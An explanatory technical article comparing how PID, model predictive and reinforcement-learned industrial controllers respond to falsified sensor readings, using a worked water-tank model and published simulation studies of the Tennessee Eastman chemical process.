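# Are learned industrial controllers more vulnerable to falsified measurements than PID and model predictive control?

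## How do PID, model predictive and learned controllers use measurements, and what can an attacker falsify?

An industrial controller is a device or program that uses measurements to keep a physical quantity in a plant, such as temperature, pressure or the level in a tank, close to a value that an operator has chosen. Anyone who can change those measurements on their way to the controller can change what the plant does without touching the control program or the valves. Control engineers have studied this problem for more than a decade, mostly for two established methods, PID control and model predictive control (MPC). PID control is a short formula that runs the great majority of control loops. MPC repeatedly uses a model of the plant to optimise future actions.

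Machine learning has added another kind, the learned controller, whose control law is at least partly fitted to data, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) or by imitating an existing controller. Small, carefully chosen changes to an input can make a neural network's output badly wrong, so false readings may disturb a plant more easily when a learned controller runs it. Whether they do depends on what each kind of controller does with a reading, which readings the attacker can change, and what "more easily" means.

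### The feedback loop and the example tank

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the loop that all these controllers share. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the result to the controller, which compares it with a target, the setpoint, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, carries out the command, and the process responds. (Control engineers call the process "the plant", whatever its size.) The sensor then measures the response and the cycle starts again, after milliseconds in fast loops and minutes in slow ones. Loops can be nested, so that one determines the setpoint of another.

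The controller receives a reported value, which can differ from the true value of the physical quantity. Without falsification, the two differ only by noise and delay, so physical errors show up in the reported value and the loop can correct them. When an attacker falsifies the measurement, the reported value no longer tracks the true value, even though everything downstream of the sensor still works as designed.

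Consider a small model plant, the example tank. It has straight sides and an area of 1 square metre. The setpoint for the level is 1.0 m and the tank overflows at 2.0 m. Water leaves at a constant 0.01 cubic metres per second, and an inflow valve lets in anything from 0 to 0.02 cubic metres per second. If h is the true level in metres and q the inflow, then

dh/dt = (q − 0.01) / 1

The level holds steady when the valve passes 0.01. It rises by 1 cm per second with the valve fully open and falls at the same rate with the valve shut. Because the outflow does not depend on the level, only the controller brings the level back towards 1.0 m. The model has no interlock, the independent protection that in a real plant would shut the valve at a high level limit whatever the controller commanded.

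### PID control

PID stands for proportional-integral-derivative. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, a widely used textbook, give the ideal law as

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt, where e = r − y

Here u is the command to the actuator, r the setpoint, y the reported value and e the error. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the accumulated error, and the derivative term to how the error is changing. The gains Kp, Ki and Kd set how strongly the command changes when the reading changes.

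PID's integral term ensures that if the loop settles, the error is zero, because any remaining error would keep changing the integral and therefore the command. Åström and Murray prove this without assuming that the plant is linear. But the controller computes the error from the sensor reading, so the proof guarantees only that the reported value matches the setpoint. The true value matches it only if the sensor is accurate.

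The derivative term amplifies measurement noise, so many engineers leave it out. A survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, cited by Åström and Murray, found that 94.4% of the controllers had only the proportional and integral terms and 3.7% had all three. Leaving the term out also matters for security, because it amplifies a sudden false jump in a reading just as it amplifies noise. A PID controller also has no model of the plant to compare readings with, so the only checks on them are whatever range checks engineers have put around the controller.

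### Model predictive control

An MPC does contain a model. Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, write down a typical version. At each sampling instant the controller searches for the sequence of future commands that minimises

Σ wy·(predicted output − setpoint)² + Σ wΔ·(change in command)²

subject to a linear model of how the plant moves from one state to the next and to the actuator's upper and lower limits. The weight wy sets how hard the controller pursues the setpoint, and wΔ how much it avoids abrupt moves. It then sends only the first command of the sequence to the plant, waits for the next measurement and solves the whole problem again.

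MPC uses measurements to estimate the plant's current state, which is the starting point for its optimisation. Sensors rarely measure every part of the state, so an estimator fills in the rest. A common form adds to the model's prediction a fraction of the gap between the prediction and the reported value. Most industrial versions also attribute a persistent gap to an outside influence, such as a leak, and estimate that disturbance so that the controller can cancel it. Unlike a PID loop, an MPC therefore computes a gap that a false reading should change, but how it uses that gap depends on its design.

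MPC and PID usually work together. Åström and Murray describe advanced control systems as hierarchies in which a high-level controller sends setpoints to PID loops, which connect directly to sensors and valves. In such a plant, a false reading can enter at either layer, or at both if they use the same sensor.

### Learned controllers

A neural policy, the purest form of learned controller, is a network that maps measurements directly to actuator commands. Reinforcement learning replaces the engineer's design step. An algorithm runs the network on a plant, nearly always a simulated one, scores the results and adjusts the network's weights to raise the long-run score. Garcés and colleagues use scores that penalise distance from the setpoint, abrupt changes of command and large commands. After training, the policy is normally a fixed function that takes very little computation to evaluate.

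A learned policy can be far more complicated than a PID law. *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher, 2023) uses a modest network with two recurrent layers of 64 and 32 units. By the usual count, the smaller layer alone has about 12,400 adjustable weights, while a PID controller has three gains. The ideal PID law also keeps the same gains at every tank level, whereas a neural policy's gain can vary with the operating point, and nobody can read it off the weights.

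Some networks are instead trained by imitation. Engineers run an existing controller, often an MPC that is too slow for the hardware, on many states, record its commands and fit a network to reproduce them. The fit usually minimises half the squared difference between the network's command and the controller's, and Abbas and colleagues use the same criterion to initialise their network as a copy of a conventional controller. A network that copies an MPC has no optimiser, and so lacks the MPC's explicit check against constraints. It may also copy the controller poorly in states that the recordings do not cover, and a falsified set of readings may well be a combination that no training run produced.

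Many designs keep a classical controller and add a learned component. In a hybrid controller, this component adjusts the gains of a PID loop or the weights of an MPC. Garcés and colleagues build both. In their PID version, a policy receives the reported value, the setpoint, the error, the previous command and the current gains. At every step it adds a small correction to each gain, and a fixed rule then clips the gains to an allowed range. Their MPC version adjusts the weights wy and wΔ in the same way. In both versions, a false reading affects the command directly through the classical control law and indirectly through the network that retunes it, though clipping limits how far the retuning can go.

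Abbas and colleagues instead train a network to correct the conventional controller's command, and the valve receives the sum of the two outputs. They tested this in simulation on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 manipulated variables. In their full design, the network contributes only when a statistical model classifies the plant's condition as abnormal. That classification also depends on measurements, so false readings could in principle switch the network on or off, though the experiments tested control performance, not attacks.

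A control system can also use learning only before operation begins. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reinforcement-learning agent searched offline for good operating settings on a simulated industrial process, and a plain PID controller then used those settings. The paper reports that the result matched the best agent's efficiency and avoided the agent's occasional failures. Falsified readings would affect this system as they would a PID loop, because no network receives measurements during operation.

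A learned supervisor sits above the control loops and chooses their setpoints without changing the loops themselves. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating and ventilation systems, lists this as one of four ways to bring reinforcement learning into PID control. The others are tuning the PID gains, replacing the PID controller and combining reinforcement learning with MPC. The review notes that the physical loop stays the same in all four, but the choice affects what an attacker can do. If falsified measurements mislead a supervisor, it can only choose a wrong setpoint within the range the engineers permit, which uncompromised PID loops will then follow.

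### What runs in real plants today

PID is by far the most widely used of the three. Åström and Murray quote a 2002 survey by Desborough and Miller of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. The figure is old, but nothing suggests that the ranking has changed. Paz Ramos and Busboom (2025), in *Systematic Review of Reinforcement Learning in Process Industries*, describe MPC as the long-dominant method where many variables interact under constraints. They reviewed 62 studies of reinforcement learning and found that most implementations remain in simulation and that the trend is towards combining it with established controllers. One reason they give is that there is no standard procedure for moving a policy from a simulator to a plant. Their search covered two academic databases, so it would miss companies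 that run learned controllers without publishing.

The best-documented exception is a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. A reinforcement learning algorithm called FKDPP controlled the column for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022. The automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm together in 2018, according to Yokogawa (2022). ENEOS Materials formally adopted it after about a year of testing. In a joint statement with ENEOS Materials, Yokogawa (2023) called this the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant, and reported that it cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the system as still in use.

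In Control Global's Yokogawa-sponsored article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura gives the fullest account of how the controller fits into the plant. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level in a purification tower while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the policy on it. For six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The policy then got direct control. It works inside rule-based limits, with the existing alarms and interlocks active, and an operator can switch it off. Sakura said that it had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

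All of this comes from the vendor and its customer and concerns normal operation. Neither the 2023 statement nor Control Global mentions a trial with falsified readings. The case also doesn't allow a clean comparison, because ENEOS chose the column after PID and advanced process control (the industry term for MPC and related methods) had failed to manage it, so the learned controller replaced human operators. Sakura said explicitly that the company did not want to replace PID loops that already worked. If other plants follow that policy, a learned controller will rarely have a PID or MPC counterpart doing the same job, and comparisons will have to come from models and testbeds.

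### What an attacker can falsify

False data injection means replacing or altering a measurement on its way to the controller. The common types differ in how the false value relates to the true one.

| Type | Reported value | On the example tank |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | True value plus a constant | Always reads 0.1 m too low |
| Drift | True value plus a growing offset | Reads 1 mm lower with each second |
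| Stuck value | One fixed number | Reads 0.9 m at every level |
| Replay | A recording of earlier normal readings | Shows yesterday's ripple around 1.0 m |

Garcés and colleagues simulate attacks that use drift, a frozen reading or amplified random noise. Their model also includes accidental faults with similar effects, such as lost data packets that leave the last value in place and a sensor bias that grows over time. Plants have always had to cope with such faults, but an attacker can choose the false value, when it appears and which sensors to falsify together.

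A reading with a bias or drift still changes when the true value changes, so the controller still gets some feedback. A stuck or replayed reading provides none, because the controller's commands cannot affect the number it acts on.

The standard falsification for the example tank is a reading stuck at 0.9 m while the true level starts at 1.0 m. The reading is wrong by only 10 cm at first, but the error grows if the controller responds to the apparent shortage by adding water. The true level then rises while the reading stays at 0.9 m, and by the time the tank overflows, the reading is wrong by 1.1 m.

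False readings are one of several ways to attack a controller. Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, list three signals that an attacker can corrupt in a reinforcement-learning system: the reward, the state observations and the commands to the actuators. Corrupting the reward matters only while the system is learning, and PID has no equivalent signal. Corrupting the commands bypasses the decision of any type of controller. Finished controllers can therefore be compared like for like only on how they respond to corrupted observations.

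Huang and colleagues also ask that any attack model include the attacker's objective, the available attacks and the attacker's knowledge. In most of the literature, the available attacks involve one of three levels of access to the sensors.

The weakest attacker can make only bounded perturbations, moving each reading by no more than a small fixed amount, say 2 cm on the tank's level sensor. Much of the research on neural networks assumes this attacker, who may use the network's own gradients to find the most damaging small change. A more capable attacker has unrestricted write access to some of the sensors and can set them to any value at any time, but the other sensors remain accurate and may contradict the false readings. The strongest attacker has unrestricted write access to every sensor, so the readings the controller receives may have no connection to the state of the plant. The example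 tank has only one sensor, so the last two attackers have the same power over it unless someone adds another instrument, such as a flow meter. The stuck reading of 0.9 m requires unrestricted write access because its error soon exceeds any small bound.

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) classifies attackers by what they know about the system, what data they can read and what they can disrupt, and applies this scheme to a laboratory process of four connected tanks under wireless control. To replay old readings, an attacker must be able to record and overwrite measurements but needs almost no knowledge of the plant. The paper also derives the greatest impact a constant bias can have while remaining small enough to escape detection, and shows that an attacker can achieve it without a perfect model. An attacker's lack of knowledge about the plant therefore gives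 little protection to any of the controllers described above.

### Four meanings of "more vulnerable"

One controller can be more vulnerable than another in at least four ways. A smaller falsification may be enough to cause trouble. The physical harm may be greater, judged by the true value rather than the reported one, such as 5 cm of extra water or an overflow. The harm may arrive faster, leaving people and protective systems less time to react. Or the attack may be harder to detect. An attack is stealthy in the strict sense if a detector can do little better than guess whether it is happening.

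These meanings can rank controllers differently. Suppose one controller responds to a false change of 1 cm by swinging the tank's valve back and forth. It is very sensitive, but the level may hardly move, and an operator would notice the valve. Suppose another ignores changes of that size but, if the reading is stuck at 0.9 m, opens the valve a little further every minute. The second controller is less vulnerable by the first meaning, even though it floods the floor.

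Single scores for resilience tend to obscure the difference. Garcés and colleagues use one called margin to maneuver, the distance from the present value to its upper limit as a share of the permitted range. With limits of 0 and 2.0 m, the example tank has a margin of 0.5 at its setpoint. Under the stuck reading, a margin computed from the reported level would stay at 0.55 until the tank overflowed, so the score is meaningful only if the experimenter computes it from the true level. Their other score, adaptive capacity, is one minus the ratio of the average squared error after recovery to the average squared error before the attack. A controller that returns exactly to its earlier accuracy therefore scores zero, the same as one that never recovers.

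## What does a PID loop do when its readings are false?

Like most loops in industry, the example tank needs only PID's proportional and integral terms. Suppose its controller has a proportional gain of 0.02 and an integral gain of 0.0001. Each metre of error raises the inflow by 0.02 cubic metres per second at once, and by a further 0.0001 for every second the error lasts. With these settings and true readings, the level recovers from a change in outflow in a few minutes without oscillating. When the tank is at rest at 1.0 m, the error is zero, so the proportional term contributes nothing and the integral term supplies all of the 0.01 cubic metres per second that balances the outflow.

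To isolate the effect of the integral, we can compare this controller with one that has only the proportional term and a fixed 0.01 added to its output. Åström and Murray call such an offset the reset value, and operators of early controllers adjusted it by hand. Integral action adjusts it automatically, which is convenient as long as the readings are true.

### A reading stuck at 0.9 m

When the reading sticks at 0.9 m, the computed error jumps to 0.1 m and stays there. The proportional term adds a constant 0.002 to the inflow. The integral term adds 0.00001 for each second that passes. With t in seconds since the reading stuck, the true level follows

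dh/dt = 0.002 + 0.00001·t

h = 1.0 + 0.002·t + 0.000005·t²

The level reaches the 2.0 m rim after about 290 seconds, when the valve is roughly three-quarters open. The proportional-only controller adds the same 0.002 throughout and overflows the tank after 500 seconds. Integral action therefore cuts the time available to intervene by about 40%.

The proof that integral action removes the error still holds, but it assumes that the loop reaches a steady state. This loop never does, because the error stays at 0.1 m, so the integral keeps growing at a constant rate.

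Integral action also makes the size of the false error matter much less. Suppose the reading sticks at 0.999 m, only 1 mm below the setpoint. The proportional-only controller would take almost 14 hours to overflow the tank, and in a real plant someone would probably notice before then. With the integral term, the tank overflows in 71 minutes. An engineer could reduce the integral gain, but halving it only delays the overflow under the 0.9 m reading from 290 to about 350 seconds. Åström and Murray show that the accumulated error after a lasting disturbance is inversely proportional to the integral gain, so halving the gain also doubles the accumulated error whenever the outflow changes in normal operation.

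The derivative term, if the loop has one, reacts only when the reading jumps. With a derivative gain of 0.1, the drop from 1.0 to 0.9 m briefly opens the valve, adding about 1 cm of water. After that the reading is constant, so its derivative is zero. In normal operation, the derivative term closes the valve somewhat when the level is rising fast. With a stuck reading it can't do this, however fast the true level rises.

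### Biased, drifting and replayed readings

A biased reading still rises and falls with the true level, which limits the harm. If the sensor always reads 0.1 m too low, the controller adds water until the reported level is 1.0 m and the true level is 1.1 m. The true level overshoots by about 1 cm, then stays at 1.1 m for as long as the bias lasts. The integral term does not make this error worse, and any controller with integral action would produce the same error.

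The harm is no longer limited when the reading drifts. If the reading falls another millimetre below the true level each second, the controller raises the level by a millimetre each second to compensate, and the tank overflows after 1,000 seconds. For most of that time, the flow through the valve is only about 10% above normal. The reported level stays within 4 cm of the setpoint and returns to 1.0 m long before the water reaches the rim. Removing the integral term delays the overflow by 50 seconds.

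| False reading | True level, proportional only | True level, proportional and integral | Reported level with the integral term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck at 0.9 m | Overflows after 500 s | Overflows after 290 s | 0.9 m throughout |
| Stuck at 0.999 m | Overflows after 14 hours | Overflows after 71 minutes | 0.999 m throughout |
| 0.1 m too low | Settles at 1.10 m | Peaks at 1.11 m, settles at 1.10 m | Returns to 1.0 m |
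| Falls behind by 1 mm each second | Overflows after 1,050 s | Overflows after 1,000 s | Within 4 cm of 1.0 m |

A replayed recording of normal ripple around 1.0 m has an average error close to zero, so the valve stays near its normal position and at first nothing happens. But the loop is no longer correcting the real level. If the outflow then rises by a tenth, the level drops by 1 mm per second and the tank is empty after 1,000 seconds, with either controller. If the recording averages slightly below the setpoint, the integral term will accumulate the difference as if it were a real shortage, as it does with the reading stuck at 0.999 m.

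The integral term therefore makes a PID loop much more vulnerable to a stuck reading but hardly affects its vulnerability to drift. Control engineers have long known that an integral can grow when it should not, and have developed several remedies. These might also help against falsified readings.

### Integral windup and the standard remedies

Windup occurs even with true readings when an actuator reaches its limit. Åström and Murray simulate a car on cruise control climbing a hill so steep that the car slows down and regains speed only slowly, even at full throttle. The car stays below its set speed for about 20 seconds, and the integral grows the whole time, although the throttle can't open any further. When the car regains its set speed, the controller's output is still above the throttle's limit, so the car overshoots and needs another 15 seconds to settle.

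Åström and Rundqwist (1989), in *Integrator Windup and How to Avoid It*, took the problem to a control conference more than three decades ago, and the literature has grown ever since. Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, review the methods and report that back-calculation is the one industry uses most. It compares the command the controller computed with the command the actuator can carry out, and feeds the difference back into the integral:

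change in integral per second = Ki·e + (limited command − computed command) / Tt

The tracking time constant Tt sets how quickly the integral comes back towards the limit. A common rule for a controller without a derivative term sets Tt equal to the integral time, Kp/Ki, which is 200 seconds on the example tank. Caparroz and colleagues find that shorter values reject disturbances better. In the limiting case, which they call instantaneous back-calculation, the correction removes the whole excess at once.

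Clamping, a simpler method, can mean keeping the integral term between fixed bounds, such as the range of flows the valve can deliver. It can also mean stopping integration while the actuator is saturated, which is a form of conditional integration. According to Controlguru, a practitioners' website, modern controllers either stop integrating at the output limits or use a velocity form, which computes changes in the command and so has no separate integral to wind up.

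None of these remedies delays the overflow of the example tank. The tank overflows after 290 seconds, but the command under the stuck reading would reach the valve's limit only after 800. Until the valve saturates, the computed and limited commands are equal, so the correction term in back-calculation is zero and the integral grows as if there were no protection. Åström and Murray point out that the extra feedback path has no effect without saturation, which they consider an advantage because anti-windup should not disturb a loop that is working normally. For the same reason, anti-windup does not correct for a stuck reading while the valve is half open.

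Anti-windup doesn't prevent the overflow even when the valve saturates earlier. If the reading sticks at 0.5 m or lower, the proportional term alone opens the valve fully, and anti-windup engages at once. It can keep the integral from growing, but it doesn't close the valve, so the tank overflows after 100 seconds with or without it.

### Recovery when true readings return

Anti-windup exists to speed up recovery, so its effect should appear once the falsification ends, but whether it does depends on how long the attack lasted. Suppose true readings return after 200 seconds, when the level is 1.6 m. The reported level jumps from 0.1 m below the setpoint to 0.6 m above it, and the proportional term shuts the valve immediately. The level returns to the setpoint 150 seconds later, dips about 3 cm below it and recovers. The command never went beyond the valve's limits, so none of the standard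 anti-windup methods would change this recovery.

If the attack lasts an hour, water spills over the rim for most of it. Without anti-windup protection, the integral term grows to more than twice the flow the valve can pass. When true readings return and show a full tank, the valve stays fully open for another minute. The level starts to fall after 160 seconds, when the inflow drops below the outflow, and comes within 10 cm of the setpoint after about 550 seconds. If a clamp has kept the integral within the valve's range, the valve shuts immediately and the level comes within 10 cm after 230 seconds. Back-calculation with a tracking time of 200 seconds gives the same result.

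Protection against windup prevents only a small part of the spill. About 32 cubic metres spill during the attack with or without it, and windup adds 1.1 cubic metres afterwards. Protection matters more where the damage comes mainly from a slow return to normal, as with a process that tolerates a short excursion but not a long one, or a tank much larger than this one.

There is another reason not to treat published anti-windup results as evidence about attacks. Caparroz and colleagues derive their tuning rules from simulated disturbances that push the process while the sensor reports it correctly. One of the main inputs to these rules is the saturation ratio, the share of the required control action that lies beyond the actuator's limit. Calculating it requires the value at which the command would settle if the actuator had no limit. If the reading is stuck, no such value exists because the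 command would grow indefinitely.

### Limiting the integral before the valve saturates

A limit helps against the stuck reading only if it acts well before the actuator runs out of range. One option is a tighter clamp. If the clamp keeps the integral term on the example tank from moving away from its normal value of 0.01 by more than a tenth, the term stops growing after 100 seconds and the tank overflows at 350 seconds instead of 290.

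Integral separation switches the integral off whenever the error is large, to avoid the windup that would follow if a large error built up the integral quickly. Caparroz and colleagues list it as another form of conditional integration. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a simulated controller for power-grid frequency. When the error is above 0.1, the controller uses only its proportional and derivative terms, and below 0.1 it adds the integral term back.

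With a threshold of 5 cm on the example tank, a reading stuck at 0.9 m lies outside the band, so the integral stays at its last value. The tank overflows after 500 seconds, as it does with the proportional-only controller. This modification delays the overflow more than any other here.

| Integral term on the example tank | Overflow with reading stuck at 0.9 m | Back within 10 cm of setpoint after a one-hour attack |
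|---|---|---|
| No protection | 290 s | 550 s |
| Clamped to the valve's range | 290 s | 230 s |
| Back-calculation, Tt = 200 s | 290 s | 230 s |
| Halted while the valve is saturated | 290 s | 205 s |
| Clamped to within a tenth of its normal value | 350 s | 115 s |
| Integral separation at 5 cm, last value held | 500 s | 130 s |

Whether this works depends on how the program switches off the integral term. The 500-second figure assumes that the program freezes the integral at 0.01. If it sets the integral to zero instead, only the proportional term remains, and the valve lets in 0.002 against an outflow of 0.01. The same false reading then makes the tank run dry in 125 seconds rather than overflow in 500.

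Even the careful version of integral separation protects against only some false readings. A reading stuck at 0.96 m stays inside the band, so the integral stays on and the tank overflows after about 535 seconds. Drift of 1 mm per second never produces a reported error above 4 cm, so the integral again stays on and the tank still overflows after 1,000 seconds. With a constant bias of 0.1 m, the integral turns off briefly but comes back on as the reported error shrinks, and the level still ends at 1.1 m. Integral separation helps against a large, abrupt and lasting false error, but only if the proportional term does not fully open the valve by itself.

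Keeping the threshold secret would add little protection, because it can be estimated from the controller's recorded inputs and outputs. Zhou and colleagues reconstructed the control law from such records to detect tampering with a controller's program, and their method estimated a threshold of 0.1 as 0.0979. Their attacks alter the controller's output or settings, and they assume that sensor readings are genuine, so they did not test integral separation against false measurements.

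Both early limits can also leave a lasting error in normal operation. Suppose the outflow from the example tank rises by a fifth, to 0.012, and stays there. The ordinary controller restores the level to 1.0 m. The tightly clamped one can supply only half the extra flow from its integral, and the proportional term supplies the rest only if an error remains, so the level settles 5 cm low. With integral separation, the error passes 5 cm before the integral has time to adjust. The integral switches off and the level settles 9.5 cm low, which is outside the band, so the integral never comes back on. *Handin 4*, a control exercise from Lund University, has students construct such a counterexample, a loop with conditional integration that settles with an error it does not remove.

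Engineers who choose among these settings trade performance in normal operation against behaviour under one kind of attack. Competent engineers could reasonably choose different settings and still call the result PID control.

### Two classical designs for one chemical plant

A plant with many loops gives engineers far more such choices, including which sensors to use and which loops set the targets of others. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues, 2022) shows directly how much these choices matter. It reports 748 simulations of the Tennessee Eastman process under two published control designs, one by Larsson and colleagues and one by Luyben and colleagues. Neither design has a learned component.

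Each simulation falsified one sensor's reading by holding it at a fixed value, and ran for up to 72 hours of plant time. It ended early if the process violated an operating limit, such as the maximum reactor pressure, because the plant then shuts down. The study therefore measures harm by the time until shutdown. In the simplest experiment, the false value was always 127, whatever the sensor measured, and nothing else disturbed the plant.

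| Constant false value, no disturbance | Larsson design | Luyben design |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors used for control | 16 | 10 |
| Setpoints computed by other loops | 12 | 1 |
| Sensors whose falsification caused a shutdown | 15 | 7 |
| Time to shutdown | 0.10 to 8.3 hours | 0.14 to 6.5 hours |
| Average time, where a shutdown occurred | 2.66 hours | 1.59 hours |
| Shutdowns within one hour | 8 | 4 |

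Which design is more robust depends on the measure. The Luyben design withstood false values on three of its ten sensors, while the Larsson design withstood them on only one of sixteen. But when shutdowns occurred, they came sooner on average under the Luyben design. The Luyben design's looser coupling might explain why fewer of its sensors could cause a shutdown. In the Larsson design, many loops take their setpoints from other loops, so one false reading can affect several. The experiments did not isolate this cause, and the two designs differ in many other ways.

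The variation within each design is larger than the difference between the two designs' averages. In the Larsson design, the slowest shutdown took about 80 times as long as the fastest. In the Luyben design, it took 45 times as long, excluding the sensors that never caused a shutdown.

Six sensors appear in both designs, so the designs can be compared on the same plant with the same sensor and false value. Neither design was consistently more robust. Falsifying three of the sensors shut the plant down sooner under the Larsson design, and the other three did so sooner under the Luyben design. The largest difference was for a sensor that took 8.3 hours to cause a shutdown under Larsson and less than 9 minutes under Luyben.

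The value 127 is a crude test because it may be absurd for one sensor and close to normal for another. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues also held each sensor at the lowest and highest values it had shown in past operation, under a range of ordinary process disturbances. These more plausible values did much less damage. Averaged over the sensors that could cause a shutdown, the plant lasted between 20 and 26 hours under both designs. These averages count a run that survived as 72 hours, so they understate how long the plant would have lasted. For the most damaging sensor, however, the average time to shutdown was only 34 to 47 minutes under the Larsson design and 39 to 41 minutes under the Luyben design. The two designs therefore have similar worst cases, despite large differences for individual sensors.

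The direction of the falsification can matter as much as the design. In the Luyben design, the plant shut down after 1.7 hours on average when one sensor was stuck at its historical minimum, and after 55 hours when the same sensor was stuck at its maximum. Similarly, a falsely low reading floods the example tank and a falsely high one drains it, and an owner may care much more about one outcome than the other.

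A design that handles ordinary disturbances better does not always last longer under false readings either. One of the standard disturbances shuts down the plant under the Larsson design even without an attack, so the researchers left it out for that design. The Luyben design can handle that disturbance, but it failed sooner than the Larsson design under the constant false value for three of the six sensors they share.

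All of these results come from simulations of a single process with one false sensor at a time, and another plant would give other numbers. They still show how easily a comparison with "classical control" could mislead. False values on the same Tennessee Eastman sensor shut down the Larsson design in 8.3 hours and the Luyben design in 9 minutes. A learned controller that kept the process running for one hour with a false value on that sensor would look far more vulnerable than classical control if compared with Larsson's design, and far less vulnerable if compared with Luyben's.

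## Does model predictive control resist false readings better than PID?

Most industrial MPCs act on a lasting false reading, as a PI loop does, even though they predict what each reading should be. They treat the gap between prediction and reading as a disturbance and adjust the plant to compensate.

### How a false reading enters an MPC

A false reading can affect a controller's command through the state estimate and through the disturbance estimate. *Cybersecurity in Process Control, Operations, and Supply Chain*, a review of security in chemical plants by Parker, Wu and Christofides, describes a controller that a false reading can affect only through the state, which the controller uses as reported.

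On the example tank, such a controller would predict the level using a constant outflow of 0.01. With weights that give it a gain of 0.02, it would respond to a reading stuck at 0.9 m exactly as the proportional-only controller does, and the tank would overflow after 500 seconds. It would also share that controller's weakness in normal operation, where the level settles 10 cm low if the outflow rises by a fifth and stays there.

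A disturbance estimate removes that error. Let ĥ be the estimated level, d the estimated outflow and y the reported level. A simple estimator for the tank is

dĥ/dt = q − d + 0.03·(y − ĥ)

dd/dt = −0.00025·(y − ĥ)

The first line corrects the predicted level towards the reading, and the second raises the estimated outflow whenever the reported level is lower than the estimated one. Suppose the MPC looks far ahead and weighs squared level errors against squared differences between the inflow and the estimated outflow. With suitable weights, and as long as no limit is active, its optimisation gives

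q = d + 0.02·(1.0 − ĥ)

A real MPC recalculates at intervals instead of continuously, but this changes the results little if the intervals are short. These settings make the comparison with the PI loop reasonably fair because a lasting change in outflow produces the same accumulated error under both controllers.

### The outflow that seems to grow

When the reading sticks at 0.9 m, the estimated level falls to 0.94 m within about a minute and stays there. The valve lets in more water than before, so the model predicts a rising level, but the reading doesn't move. The estimator raises its outflow estimate to account for the missing water, and the optimiser opens the valve further to replace it. From then on, the estimated outflow grows by 0.00001 every second, the same rate as the PI loop's integral term.

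The tank overflows after about 330 seconds, compared with 290 under PI control. By then the estimated outflow is 0.0136, although the true outflow has stayed at 0.01.

| False reading | PI | MPC, outflow assumed constant | MPC, outflow estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck at 0.9 m | Overflows after 290 s | Overflows after 500 s | Overflows after 330 s |
| Stuck at 0.999 m | Overflows after 71 minutes | Overflows after 14 hours | Overflows after 72 minutes |
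| 0.1 m too low | Settles at 1.10 m | Settles at 1.10 m | Settles at 1.10 m |
| Falls behind by 1 mm each second | Overflows after 1,000 s | Overflows after 1,050 s | Overflows after 1,000 s |

The extra 40 seconds come from the estimator, which moves only part of the way towards the false reading. This also slows the controller's response to true readings. If the outflow really rises by a tenth, the level dips 5 cm under this MPC and just under 4 cm under PI. One advantage of the MPC is that it has no windup to recover from after the valve saturates, because its estimator uses the flow the valve actually delivers and so the estimated outflow cannot diverge.

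The estimator's inference is reasonable. If the tank had a real leak that grew by 0.00001 every second, the true level would settle at exactly 0.9 m, the estimates and valve commands would be the same as with the stuck reading, and opening the valve would be correct. Only the start would differ, because no leak can lower the level by 10 cm in an instant. *Control System Cyberattack Resilience and Discoverability for Nonlinear Systems with Changing Dynamics* describes the general problem. When a process's behaviour changes over time, predictions stop matching measurements even without an attack, so the mismatch alone doesn't reveal its cause.

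### Constraints on levels and on moves

Suppose the example tank's engineers add a constraint that the predicted level must never exceed 1.8 m. With the reading stuck at 0.9 m, every prediction starts at 0.94 m and rises towards 1.0 m, so the constraint never affects the solution. The true level passes 1.8 m after about 285 seconds, while the predicted levels are still at least 80 cm below the limit.

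The same thing can happen in a more elaborate controller. Oyama and Durand's *Control System Cyberattack Detection using Lyapunov-Based Economic Model Predictive Control* simulated a chemical reactor under an MPC whose constraints are meant to keep the concentration and temperature inside a stability region, the set of states from which the controller can bring the reactor back. The controller received constant false readings of concentration and temperature that lay inside that region. The true state drifted out of the region, although the controller enforced its constraints throughout.

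Constraints on the commands are more dependable, because the controller sets those commands itself. If the MPC can change the tank's inflow by at most 0.0001 per second, the tank takes about 150 seconds to overflow when the reading is stuck at zero, compared with 100 seconds under the ordinary PI loop, which opens the valve fully at once. The limit makes no difference when the reading is stuck at 0.9 m, because the valve never moves that fast. Engineers can put the same limit on the output of a PI loop.

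### What the model adds

A model becomes more useful when the plant has a second sensor. Suppose the tank's outlet has a flow meter. Under the stuck reading, the meter still shows 0.01 while the estimated outflow grows. An alarm that sounds when the two differ by a tenth would go off after about 70 seconds, when the true level is 1.10 m. An engineer could add the same check to a PI loop, but would first have to write down how inflow, outflow and level are related, which an MPC's model already includes.

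Oyama and Durand analyze a plant that uses this kind of cross-check. It has several estimators, each using its own set of measurements, and only one of them supplies the MPC. If that estimator's output differs from the others by more than noise and ordinary disturbances can explain, the plant goes into an emergency shutdown. They prove that the true state stays inside the stability region until the shutdown is triggered, provided that the attack reaches only the estimator that supplies the MPC and that the sampling interval and disturbances are small enough. The proof does not cover an attacker who can falsify every sensor's readings at will.

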